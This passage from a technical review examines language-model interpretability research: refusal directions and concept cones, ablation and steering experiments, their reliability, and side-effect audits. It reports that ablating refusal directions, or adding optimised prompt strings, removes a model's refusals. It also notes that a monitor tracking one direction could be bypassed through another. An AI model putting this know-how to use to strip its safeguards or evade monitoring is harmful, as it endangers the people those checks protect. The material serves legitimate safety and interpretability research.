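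Different directions in a cone sometimes worked on different prompts. For each prompt, Wollschläger and colleagues ablated several directions from Gemma 2 2B's four-dimensional cone and kept the most successful attempt. This worked better than the same number of randomised attempts with one direction when there were few attempts. With many attempts, chance variation in the model's answers mattered more than the choice of direction.

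A cone of working directions doesn't require several mechanisms, however. Suppose the average harmful request has the activation (1, 1, 1), the average harmless one has (0, 0, 0), and a later layer decides whether to refuse from a single weighted sum:

s(x) = x₁ + x₂ − x₃

The first two entries count towards refusal and the third counts against it, so the harmful request's activation, (1, 1, 1), scores 1. Ablating (1, 0, 0) leaves (0, 1, 1), and ablating (0, 1, 0) leaves (1, 0, 1), both of which score 0. For any unit vector (a, b, 0) with a and b non-negative, ablation lowers the score to −2ab, which is zero or less, and adding the vector to a harmless request raises the score by a + b. All of these directions pass both tests and together form a two-dimensional cone, although the model computes only one refusal score. The difference in means, (1, 1, 1), also passes.

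This is possible because the vector that reads the signal, (1, 1, −1), differs from the one that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, so an intervention can change the reading in many ways. The size of a cone measures how many directions work as interventions, which may be more than the number of mechanisms.

### Directions that affect each other later

Perpendicular directions look as if they should be independent. If rᵀv = 0, ablating v has no effect on the component along r at that layer:

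rᵀ(x − vvᵀx) = rᵀx

Ablating a direction alters the input to every later layer. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, and tracked both through the layers on 128 harmful instructions. When they ablated either one, the other became weaker in later layers. Some apparently separate directions may therefore be successive steps of one process.

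They proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent across a set of layers if, at every layer l in the set,

cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, λ) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾ with μ ablated, λ)

and the same holds with λ and μ exchanged. Here x⁽ˡ⁾ is the activation at layer l, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Ablating one direction must leave the other's cosine with the activation unchanged all the way through the network. In practice the search only penalises departures from this, and it measures them on harmful prompts at the last token. Two directions that pass could still interact on other inputs or at other positions.

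Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction that was almost independent of the difference in means by this measure, then another that was independent of both, and so on. Each removed refusal much more often than a random vector did, but the later ones were less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together removed more refusals, and ablating four removed more than ablating the difference-in-means direction alone. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers gave no such improvement. They also searched for strings that suppress the first of the new directions. The resulting prompts got past refusal 36% of the time, about as often as ablating that direction did.

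These results are good evidence that refusal depends on more than one direction, but weaker evidence for the "distinct mechanisms" that Wollschläger and colleagues infer, because two independent directions can contribute to the same decision. In the example with three numbers, ablating the first entry leaves the second unchanged. (Its cosine rises because the activation has become shorter, but the change would be negligible in an activation with thousands of other entries.) Ablating both gives a score of −1, lower than ablating either alone, so the effects accumulate even though both entries contribute to a single score.

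The refusal directions probably contribute to a shared total, or different requests rely on different directions. The model is unlikely to have two complete mechanisms that each trigger refusal on the same request, because ablating a single direction often stops refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues trained all their directions towards the same target responses, which they generated with the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that using the same targets may have kept the search from finding more distinct mechanisms.

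### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. A user may ask a text-only model to transcribe a recording, forget to include the document to be summarised, or ask the model about its childhood. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, by Joad and colleagues, covers 11 categories of prompts. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two involve abilities or experiences that the model doesn't have, two involve missing or unanswerable information, and one uses prompts from a test of over-refusal. Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each category in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, using the difference in means between 32 prompts from that category and 32 benign prompts.

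In Gemma, the cosine between the directions for two categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crime had a cosine of 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and over-refusal were nearly perpendicular, at −0.06. Broadly, the directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for missing abilities or information. Sampling noise cannot explain the differences, since directions from different samples of the same category had cosines of 0.97 to 0.99.

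A cosine of 0.5 is far above the value of about 0.02 expected for random directions in a space this large, which might suggest that the categories share a refusal component. But most of these directions came from subtracting the average of the same pool of benign prompts, and that alone creates similarity. Let the average activations of two categories and the benign pool be three perpendicular vectors A, B and C of length one. Then

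cos(A − C, B − C) = (C·C) / (√2 · √2) = 1/2

The two categories in this example have nothing in common, yet their directions have a cosine of 0.5. Only interventions can show whether the directions in a real model share anything that matters for refusal.

Joad and colleagues steered the models with each direction on 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign. They chose the prompts so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each group. At the highest strength, Gemma refused 92–100% of the harmful prompts and 93–100% of the benign ones, whichever direction they used. Results for Llama and Qwen were similar, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect.

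Agreement at this strength is not very informative, because the model refuses almost everything whichever direction is used. At a moderate strength of 30, Gemma's over-refusal rate ranged from 38% with the direction for questions that treat the model as a person to 82% with the direction for unqualified advice. Still, the directions seem to trade refusal against over-refusal in much the same way, but at different strengths. The crime direction gave 98% refusal and 66% over-refusal at strength 30, while the direction for questions that treat the model as a person needed a strength of 60 to reach 100% and 66%. One would expect this if both directions contained a common refusal component and the crime direction contained more of it.

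The wording of the refusals varied more. Joad and colleagues asked Gemma how to steal money from an old lady. When steered with one direction, Gemma replied that it was not a person and could not steal. With another it replied that it did not understand the question, and with a third that theft is illegal. When they used the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, all the Gemma refusals they classified cited the model's nature or abilities. The pattern was weaker elsewhere. With the corresponding direction, Llama and Qwen most often gave safety reasons.

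Joad and colleagues examined whether the directions simply reflect the subjects of the prompts. They found that every category covered many subjects, which counts against this explanation. They also rewrote prompts to keep the subject but change the kind of refusal they invited, then recomputed the directions. Turning safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals citing the model's limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites changed the count by only 4 to 7, and the remaining two had no measurable effect. The kind of refusal therefore has some influence on the direction, but the evidence that it is the main influence is weak.

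### Why ablation transferred poorly

Ablation gave much less uniform results than steering. Joad and colleagues measured how many refusals became non-refusals after they ablated a direction, using a shared pool of harmful prompts from all 11 categories. Most single-category directions did little, particularly in Gemma, where the best one flipped 14.1% of refusals. A direction from a mixture of all the categories flipped 87.1% in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama and 81.1% in Gemma. Joad and colleagues conclude that the categories share a refusal core that no single-category direction captures well.

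Their detailed results complicate this. The three figures belong to two other ways of choosing prompts. Qwen's 87.1% comes from a curated set taken from one dataset, WildGuardMix, and the figures for Llama and Gemma come from the best of five samples of short questions that the model had plainly refused. An even mixture of the 11 categories did much worse:

| Prompts used to find the direction | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
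|---|---|---|---|
| One category, median of 11 | 6.5% | 19.5% | 1.3% |
| The WildGuardMix safety category | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Curated WildGuardMix prompts | 87.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% |
| Even mixture of 11 categories, average of five samples | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |
| Short, plainly refused questions, best of five samples | 63.4% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

A single direction can thus remove most refusals in each model, but mixing categories does not explain why it works. Two directions from the same dataset flipped 12.5% and 87.1% of Qwen's refusals, so the selection of prompts within a source matters a great deal. Some single-category directions in Gemma failed even on their own kind of refusal. The hate-speech direction flipped only 0.6% of refusals in the safety and content-policy cluster, which includes hate speech. When a direction fails on its own category, its poor transfer to others is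 hard to interpret as evidence of separate mechanisms. These directions may have the same fault as the harm direction that had picked up chemistry. Drawing more samples of the same kind does not remove such a bias.

The choice of direction may also explain an apparent contradiction. In the main text, Joad and colleagues report that ablating a safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, and in Gemma none remained for crime, hate speech or inappropriate topics. Yet the WildGuardMix safety direction flipped only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals in the pool of prompts shared by all directions. The two tests probably used different directions, since the curated WildGuardMix direction flipped 95.7% of Gemma's safety refusals in the shared pool, close to the main-text result. The prompts also differed, as the main-text test had a separate set for each category, with 47 harmful prompts that Gemma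 normally refuses. But safety prompts make up most of the shared pool as well, so the change of prompts is unlikely to account for so large a gap.

In both tests, refusals about missing abilities or information were harder to remove. In the first, 34% to 45% of them survived in Gemma. In the second, even the most effective direction flipped only 40.6% of them, compared with 96.9% of safety refusals. Joad and colleagues take this as a sign of further refusal components. They may be right, but some of these requests have no compliant answer. For example, a model can't translate a recording that the user hasn't supplied, even with its refusal direction removed. Some of the surviving refusals may therefore be accurate statements about what the model can do. The classifier also tended to count requests for clarification as refusals, and human annotators disagreed on these.

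### A shared core and a specialised tail

To see what the 11 directions have in common, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders for Gemma and Llama, whose learned directions, or latents, are each inactive on most inputs. For each category, they ranked the latents by how much more often they were active on harmful prompts that the model refused than on benign prompts that it answered. Steering with the average of the ten highest-ranked latents raised refusal and over-refusal together, as the original directions had. Random sets of latents had much weaker effects.

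Joad and colleagues then compared the top 1,000 of Gemma's 16,384 latents across 11 categories of refusal. In a middle layer, any two categories shared between 767 and 977 of these latents. Most categories had fewer than 11 latents that appeared on no other list, but incomplete requests had 43, requests beyond the model's abilities had 53 and one of the safety categories had 87. They describe this as a core that all kinds of refusal reuse, with a tail of latents for particular subjects or styles. They also report that 893 latents in this layer appear on all 11 lists, which cannot be right if two of the lists share only 767, but the pairwise counts still support the idea of a shared core.

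A simple linear model explains how directions with a common core can agree under steering and fail under ablation. Let the first entry of an activation be the core and the other two be tails for different categories, so that the two refusal directions are

r₁ = (1, 1, 0), r₂ = (1, 0, 1)

The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding either one increases the core by 1, so both cause the same amount of refusal, though their tails can give it a different style. Ablating r₁ from a refusal of the second kind, with activation (1, 0, 1), leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1). Half of the core remains, which may be enough for the model to keep refusing. Ablating the average of the two directions, (1, 0.5, 0.5), instead leaves (0, −0.5, 0.5), which has no core.

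This model predicts that a pooled direction will work, which is the result Joad and colleagues emphasise. It also predicts that each direction will remove its own kind of refusal and that an even mixture will work well on all kinds, but neither happened reliably. The core may be real, but averaging over categories doesn't reliably isolate it.

What the core consists of is also somewhat unclear. A list of 1,000 latents is long enough to include many that barely distinguish refusal from compliance. Joad and colleagues had a language model name the most important latents based on the prompts that activated them most, and the names varied with the set of prompts used. One latent seemed to respond to requests for harmful public messages in the combined data, but to requests for pictures or audio among prompts about abilities the model lacks. Such a latent might represent a common feature of the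 requests instead of a step in refusing them. All the measurements also come from the token just before the reply, where different reasons for refusing may already have merged into a plan to refuse.

### One decision with several inputs

The best evidence for the one-direction account is that ablating a well-chosen vector removes most refusals from a varied pool, in models from different developers. The steering results also support it, since directions that Joad and colleagues derived from very different prompts moved Gemma along a similar trade-off. If each kind of refusal had its own complete mechanism, we would have no reason to expect either result.

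The effects of independent directions accumulate in Gemma 2 2B, and refusals return in Llama-2 with a system prompt. Both findings count against the one-direction account. Its defenders can treat category directions that transfer poorly as bad estimates, but they cannot dismiss these findings so easily. The account also cannot explain why directions that hardly affect each other's representation can each reduce refusal.

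Most of the evidence on both sides fits an account in which several signals contribute to one decision to refuse. Ablating some vectors would remove enough of the total signal to stop most refusals, ablating others would remove less, and a system prompt could add a contribution that the usual vector misses. On this reading, refusal has a direction that is sufficient and, for ordinary harmful requests, often necessary. That direction is not unique, and the lower TruthfulQA scores after ablation show that it is not fully specific to refusal. A monitor that tracks only the difference-in-means direction could therefore miss a prompt that suppresses refusal through another direction.

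### Why this is not yet nonlinearity

A concept cone is made of weighted sums with non-negative weights, so it is not curved, though the word "cone" may suggest that. In the example with s(x) = x₁ + x₂ − x₃, the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 lies in the same plane as the cone but outside it. Ablating it from (1, 1, 1) has no effect, because the first two entries cancel in the dot product. The plane therefore contains both useful and useless directions, even though the model is linear throughout.

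Interference between perpendicular directions is not proof of nonlinearity either. Wollschläger and colleagues attribute it to the nonlinear transformations in the network, and those may well contribute, but a linear layer can produce the same effect. Suppose a layer reads the component along r and writes it along a perpendicular unit vector v:

x′ = x + v(rᵀx)

The component along v after this layer is vᵀx + rᵀx. Ablating r before the layer leaves only vᵀx. This weakens the second direction, as in the experiment, even though the layer only adds and multiplies by fixed numbers.

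A test for nonlinearity has to measure the score that determines refusal rather than count refused prompts, because a refusal is all or nothing. Suppose a model refuses whenever a linear score is above 0.5, and a harmful request scores 1. Two interventions that each lower the score by 0.3 have no visible effect separately, since 0.7 is still above the threshold, but together they lower it to 0.4 and the model stops refusing. The combined effect on behaviour is larger than the sum of the separate effects, even though the effects on the score are additive.

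## Steering experiments: how reliably a direction changes behaviour

To test whether a direction is sufficient for a behaviour, researchers usually steer on many prompts and report the average change, but the average can rise even if steering has the opposite effect on many of them. For example, if steering raises an honesty score by 2 on two thirds of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average rises by 1. A developer who relied on that average would make the model less honest on a third of prompts.

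### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to analyse how the effect varies from one input to the next. They used 40 datasets of questions about attitudes, personality and risky behaviour, and two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Each question has one answer that matches the behaviour and one that doesn't, labelled A and B or Yes and No. They scored the model's leaning by

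m = logit(matching answer) − logit(other answer)

Tan and colleagues applied steering vectors at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and, for each input, fitted a line to the scores for the target behaviour. They called an input anti-steerable if the slope was negative, meaning that the vector made the behaviour less likely instead of more likely. On several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable.

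Any drop in m counts, however small, so a rate near 50% doesn't mean that half of the answers changed for the worse. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would lower m on roughly half of the inputs by chance, so a rate near 50% suggests that the vector is useless for that dataset.

Part of the variation came from the answer labels. Tan and colleagues had randomised which label marked the matching answer, but some vectors still worked better when it was A and others when it was B. Suppose a vector raises the matching answer by 0.5 relative to the other answer, and also raises A by 0.8 relative to B. The score goes up by 1.3 when the matching answer is A and down by 0.3 when it is B. The average effect is 0.5, but half of the inputs are anti-steerable, meaning that the vector lowers their score.

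In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) asked whether better training prompts would make steering more reliable. They steered layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 of these behaviour datasets. The training prompts came in seven types, each containing one or more of three elements: a filled-in answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. They computed each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions.

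Every prompt type had a positive average effect overall, and none was clearly best. Braun's master's thesis, posted in February 2026, gives the full results. Steering moved 29% to 43% of test inputs in the wrong direction, depending on the prompt type. The share was 9.5% to 22.5% for the six most steerable behaviours and around half for the six least steerable. For those six, some prompt types had a negative average effect.

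A shortage of data is unlikely to explain why some datasets are hard to steer. For most datasets, a steering vector computed from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500. Datasets that were hard to steer with one prompt type also tended to be hard to steer with the others. Tan and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.77 between how steerable datasets were in one of their two models and in the other. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the behaviour itself or from how the questions test it.

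### Two predictors of success

Braun and colleagues studied steering vectors computed by averaging the activation differences of individual training pairs. They found two properties of the training activations that predict how well a vector will work, one of which is how closely these differences agree in direction. On the most steerable datasets the differences pointed in similar directions, while on the least steerable ones many were almost perpendicular to their average.

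Differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, which makes the steering vector shorter. In the thesis, individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences have the same length, their average cosine with the vector is the inverse of this ratio, which gives about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and less than 0.25 for the least.

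The other predictor is how well the two sets of activations separate along the steering direction. Braun measured this with the discriminability index,

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋))

which divides the gap between the two averages by the typical spread around them. A high d′ went with larger effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple measures of separation also correlate with steerability in other model families, after controlling for major confounders.

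Braun concludes that the least steerable behaviours probably have nonlinear representations, but low agreement among the individual differences doesn't establish this on its own. When the prompts include the answer, for example, each one also contains the difference between the tokens "A" and "B", subtracted in one order or the other. These token differences cancel in the average but make the individual differences disagree, even if the behaviour itself lies along a single direction.

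Separation along some other direction is a poor guide to how well steering works. Braun found that a logistic regression probe could separate the two sets of activations with little overlap even for behaviours that were hard to steer. But the probe was tested on the same 1,000 activations it was fitted to, and in 4,096 dimensions a linear classifier can separate almost any labelling of that many points. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested probes on new examples. On one benchmark, the probes detected whether a model's written reasoning would acknowledge a cue in the prompt with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.98. On another, probe accuracy for four kinds of cue had no relationship with how well steering worked. Four kinds of cue are too few to rule out a weak relationship, but a good probe doesn't guarantee a good steering vector.

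### Why steering can backfire

A Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point, shows what determines the effect on a given input. Let h be the activation at the steered layer, v the steering vector and f(h) the resulting score for the behaviour. Then

f(h + αv) ≈ f(h) + α∇f(h)·v + ½α²vᵀHv

The gradient ∇f(h) measures how quickly the score changes with each entry of h, and the Hessian H describes how the gradient changes with h. When α is small, the middle term accounts for most of the change in the score. An input is therefore anti-steerable at small strengths if its gradient points against v (∇f(h)·v < 0).

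If f is linear, then f(h) = wᵀh + c, the gradient is w for every input, and H is zero. Steering changes every score by αwᵀv. A poorly estimated v can make this change small or even negative when f is linear, but the change will still be the same for all inputs. If the same vector raises f on some inputs and lowers it on others, the gradient must vary between inputs, which is evidence of nonlinearity.

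The earlier example of infection and vaccination shows how this can happen. Harm was f(h) = h₁h₂, with h₁ = ±1 for promoting or preventing and h₂ = ±1 for infection or vaccination. The gradient is (h₂, h₁), so steering towards "promote", with v = (1, 0), raises harm when the prompt is about infection and lowers it when the prompt is about vaccination. If two thirds of the prompts are about infection, the average effect is positive even though a third of the inputs are anti-steerable.

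Multiple-choice tests complicate the inference, because the score is logit(A) − logit(B) when A labels the answer that shows the behaviour and logit(B) − logit(A) when B does. A vector that simply favours A therefore has opposite effects on the two groups of questions, even in a linear network. If the path from the steered activation to the answer were entirely linear, steering would add the same amount to logit(A) − logit(B) on every question, and the average effect on a balanced test would be zero. Since most vectors have a positive average effect, later layers must combine the behaviour with the labelling of the answers nonlinearly. The model could still store the behaviour itself along one direction. However, much of the variation on many of Tan and colleagues' datasets remained after they accounted for the labels.

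At larger strengths the last term takes over, because it grows with α². In the infection example, take a request to prevent vaccination, (−1, −1), and steer with v = (1, 1). The score is

f = (−1 + α)² = 1 − 2α + α²

It falls from 1 to 0 at α = 1, then rises and passes its original value at α = 2. The same input is anti-steerable at low strength but steerable at high strength, because by then the vector has moved it past the harmless midpoint to a request to promote infection.

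Something similar may happen in language models, but strong steering also damages the text. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) found that about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. A strength of 8 almost always shifted the logits, but often made the completions incoherent or off-topic. The expansion is less reliable this far from the original activation because it omits higher-order terms.

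A linear account can explain some steering failures. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) classified the prompts on which steering failed to produce the target token. In 30–90% of these failures, depending on the model family, the activation had a negative component along the steering direction before steering. A linear model would fail in the same way, because adding a fixed vector may not move an input past the threshold if it starts far away. Another 10–27% of the failures fell in the paper's "chaotic regime", where the model is very sensitive to small perturbations and steering has almost no effect. Nonlinearity is a more plausible explanation for these failures.

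### Highly sensitive directions

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured curvature directly. They worked with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on four tasks (positive sentiment, correcting misconceptions, respectful replies and refusal) at three layers each, which gives 36 conditions. For each condition they chose a token that signals the desired behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and defined a loss:

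L = −log p(target token)

Azizi and colleagues then estimated the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss with respect to the steering vector, which they call the steering Hessian. Its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues (by absolute value) are the directions in which the loss curves most. They took the part of the usual steering vector that lay in the span of the top 15 of these directions, rescaled it and steered with it alone. The rate of reversed behaviour was between 53% and 100% in all 36 conditions, and was 100% at every layer for refusal in Llama.

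These rates are hard to compare with those for anti-steerable inputs. Azizi and colleagues count an input as reversed if the target token is less likely than an opposing token, and their formula has no comparison with the unsteered model. An input on which the model already preferred the opposing token could therefore count as reversed even if steering helped. Random directions produced rates of 60–86% in most conditions, so a rate of 53% or even 80% is not clearly specific to sharp directions.

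High curvature of this loss doesn't imply a nonlinear representation either. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation, and p the vector of token probabilities, the Hessian for one input is

α²[Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + curvature of the logits]

The first term comes from converting logits to probabilities, so it would remain even if the logits were exactly linear in the activation. Azizi and colleagues say it typically dominates.

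However, their correction works well in practice. Removing the sharp part, which makes up only 1–5% of the steering vector's squared length, improved generated text in all 25 conditions they tested. The largest gains were for refusal. A vector meant to strengthen refusal instead cut Qwen's refusal rate from 78% to 36–44%. Without its sharp part, the vector raised the rate to 88–98%. Reversing the original vector was less effective. At one layer it gave a rate of 68%, compared with 98% for the corrected vector.

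A linear model can explain how such a small component does so much damage. Suppose the score is f(h) = h₁ − 6h₂ and the steering vector is (1, 0.2). The second entry accounts for only 4% of the vector's squared length, but the score is six times as sensitive to h₂ as to h₁, so adding the vector changes the score by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. Without the second entry, the change would be +1.

Details of the experiment suggest such a fault. Azizi and colleagues computed each vector from 20 pairs of prompts, far fewer than the 150 that gave stable vectors for most of Braun's datasets. They also tried the kind of refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues used. Its sharp share was about half as large, and it reached 100% refusal without correction. The study is good evidence that small errors can ruin a steering vector, but weaker evidence that the behaviours themselves are nonlinear.

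### Which behaviours can be steered

Multiple-choice tests don't show whether a vector can change how a model writes. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and had GPT-4.1 rate its open-ended answers from 0 to 100. As a baseline, they prompted Llama to adopt each behaviour.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
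| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for a fifth category, style and formatting, varied widely. Steering worked for double spacing but often did worse than the baseline for capital letters. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can amplify dispositions a model already has but cannot easily supply knowledge, such as the facts of Marie Curie's life. This explanation fits the results for public figures, but it fits those for capital letters less obviously, because writing in capitals requires no special knowledge. The scores measure the trait after steering, so they also depend on how strongly the model shows that trait without steering.

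For most behaviours, the trait score rose with steering strength and then fell. In the Taylor expansion, a positive gradient term and a negative curvature term produce such a curve, with a peak at α = −(∇f·v)/(vᵀHv). But the answers also became steadily less coherent and relevant as strength increased, so the score may have fallen only because the judge could no longer recognise the trait in garbled text.

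Bas and Novak also found that the size of the difference between positive and negative examples did not predict success (r = −0.045). This seems to contradict Braun, but Braun's measure, d′, divides the difference by the spread, and two sets with a large difference can still overlap if they are widely spread. Braun also tested changes to an answer token, which is much easier to shift than the whole replies Bas and Novak tested. It is still uncertain whether d′ predicts success in open-ended writing.

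### Different vectors with the same effect

If a vector steers well, one might infer that it represents the behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this inference fails because many different vectors have the same effect. For small strengths, steering changes the logits by about αJv, where J is again the matrix of derivatives. If another vector v₀ has no effect on the logits, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

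J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

No test of the model's output can distinguish the vectors v and v + v₀, even though they can point in very different directions. If any such v₀ exists, infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v.

The proof has a gap, because J depends on the prompt. A vector that has no effect on one prompt may affect another, and full equivalence requires a v₀ that has no effect on any prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath support their case by showing that activations from 200 prompts vary mainly along 57 to 139 of the thousands of possible directions. But 200 activations can vary along at most 199 directions, and changes along the remaining directions may still affect later layers.

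They also tested the claim on five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Changing v by adding a random perpendicular vector of length one made little difference to classifier scores for the generated text. The average effect size was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and anything below 0.2 is conventionally considered negligible. But in a separate test, on prompts of the same kind as those used to compute v, the effect size reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. When they made the perpendicular vector as long as v, it moved the logits 0.54 to 1.05 times as far as v did. The added vectors therefore had a clear effect on the output, even when classifier scores barely changed.

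In another comparison, the difference-in-means vector and one from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, led to similar scores, even though for sentiment in Llama they pointed in largely opposite directions (their cosine was −0.54). The similar scores may mean that both vectors steer equally well, or that neither has much effect.

Successful steering still doesn't identify a unique vector. Even in a linear model, a cone of directions can raise a single refusal score, and the 11 refusal directions from Joad and colleagues are a practical example. Braun's seven prompt types also produced vectors that tended to succeed on the same datasets, though their cosines ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. They were not fully interchangeable, because the effects of some pairs were negatively correlated across individual inputs.

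This matters when researchers reuse a steering vector as a detector. Two vectors that steer identically can give different readings, because

(v + v₀)ᵀh = vᵀh + v₀ᵀh

and the last term can be large even if v₀ has no effect on the output. A vector that makes a model more honest may therefore be a poor lie detector.

### From answer tokens to deployed models

Most of the evidence on anti-steerable inputs comes from the logits of a single answer token. These logits may change without changing the chosen answer, and small changes at the first token can have large effects later. For instance, when Azizi and colleagues removed the sharp part of a vector, the token-level scores hardly changed, but the generated text changed greatly. A vector that works for one kind of writing may also work less well for another. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested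 36 vectors and found that their effects dropped significantly when the task changed to summarising or writing emails.

The models in the main studies had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current ones. Steering may also be unreliable in larger models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three techniques on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and many of the models showed no improvement. None of the three techniques was difference-in-means steering, so the results are only indirect evidence about it.

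Steering can show that a vector affects a behaviour in a particular model, and on what share of a set of prompts. To show that the effect is nonlinear, researchers would need to use the same output measure f for every input, such as logit(A) − logit(B), and check whether ∇f(h)·v, its slope along the steering vector v at activation h, varies between inputs. Even then, the steered layer could represent the behaviour along a single direction, and the nonlinearity could arise in later layers that convert this representation into an answer.

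## Side-effect audits: what else steering changes

A steering vector can reliably produce its target behaviour and still lack specificity because it changes other behaviours too. Ablating the refusal direction lowers TruthfulQA scores, which researchers learned only because they ran that test. A side-effect audit measures a long list of behaviours every time, whether or not anyone expects them to change.

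### An audit of 67 behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) listed 67 things an AI assistant might do, such as giving examples, asking for clarification, showing empathy or refusing a borderline request. They tested Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each behaviour, they computed a difference-in-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts, then steered the model at five strengths on 96 prompts. They generated four answers per prompt at each strength, or about 128,000 answers per model. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

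The prompts came from six sets so that different behaviours had a chance to appear. The sets included ambiguous requests, coding problems, messages from upset customers and borderline-harmful requests. For each prompt, Ong and colleagues fitted a line to the scores across steering strengths from negative to positive. The average slope measures how much steering one behaviour changes another. The researchers kept the strengths within a range where the text stayed coherent, and counted only vectors that changed their target behaviour as intended, which left 47 to 52 per model.

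In 33% to 50% of the pairs, steering one behaviour had a statistically significant effect on the other, which amounts to 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median side effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths. The largest in Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, when steering towards clear explanations of policy made the model volunteer more suggestions.

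As a control, Ong and colleagues steered with random directions at 7.5 times the usual strength, and scores changed by only about 0.007 points. This suggests that the couplings depend on the particular vectors, though the control covered only six cells of the design and used one random seed. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. A second judge model ranked the answers almost identically, but a human rater, one of the researchers, agreed well with the judge on only 4 of 15 behaviours.

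One pattern explains about 64% of the variance in the effects. Vectors at one end make answers more elaborate, with more examples, explanations and suggestions, while vectors at the other end make them terse. The pattern remained after Ong and colleagues adjusted the scores for the length of each answer, so the effect of length on the judge doesn't fully explain it. In unsteered answers, the strongest pattern explained no more than 10% of the variance, which suggests that the list of behaviours doesn't produce the pattern by itself.

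Many side effects therefore have a common cause. Vectors for thoroughness and initiative may both act largely by making answers more elaborate. But roughly half of the couplings came mostly from something else, as did most of the effects on the core safety behaviours in the Gemma models. A developer who corrected only for elaboration would miss many of the side effects that matter for safety.

### Opposite effects in a linear model

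In 18% to 26% of the pairs that were coupled in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for instance, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The result replicated for nearly all of these pairs when Ong and colleagues retested them on separate halves of the prompts.

This may look like evidence against the linear account, but a linear model can produce it easily. Let vᵢ be the steering vector for behaviour i, and let gⱼ describe how sensitive behaviour j is to each entry of the activation. The effect of steering i on j is then gⱼ·vᵢ. Take

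v_A = (1, 0), g_A = (1, −2)

v_B = (0, 1), g_B = (1, 1)

Each vector raises its own behaviour by 1. Steering A also raises B by 1 (g_B·v_A = 1), while steering B lowers A by 2 (g_A·v_B = −2). These effects differ because each behaviour has one vector for changing it and another for measuring it, like the writing and reading vectors of a feature. They would have to be equal only if each behaviour had the same vector for both.

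The opposite signs do show that one pattern is not enough. If elaboration were the only thing at work, each effect would be a product sᵢtⱼ, where sᵢ is how much vector i increases elaboration and tⱼ is how behaviour j responds. The two effects between A and B multiply to

(s_A t_B)(s_B t_A) = (s_A t_A)(s_B t_B)

When both vectors raise their own behaviours, the right-hand side is positive, so the two effects must have the same sign. Opposite signs therefore require at least two dimensions, as in the numerical example.

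Ong and colleagues also tested whether scores changed linearly with steering strength. They rejected linearity for 12%, 20% and 23% of prompts in the three models, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The curvature was small, with a squared term typically explaining only another 6% to 7.5% of the variance. The response at these strengths is therefore close to linear on most prompts. The slope can still vary between prompts, as it does with anti-steerable inputs, so gⱼ in this example corresponds to an average over prompts.

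### Forecasting side effects

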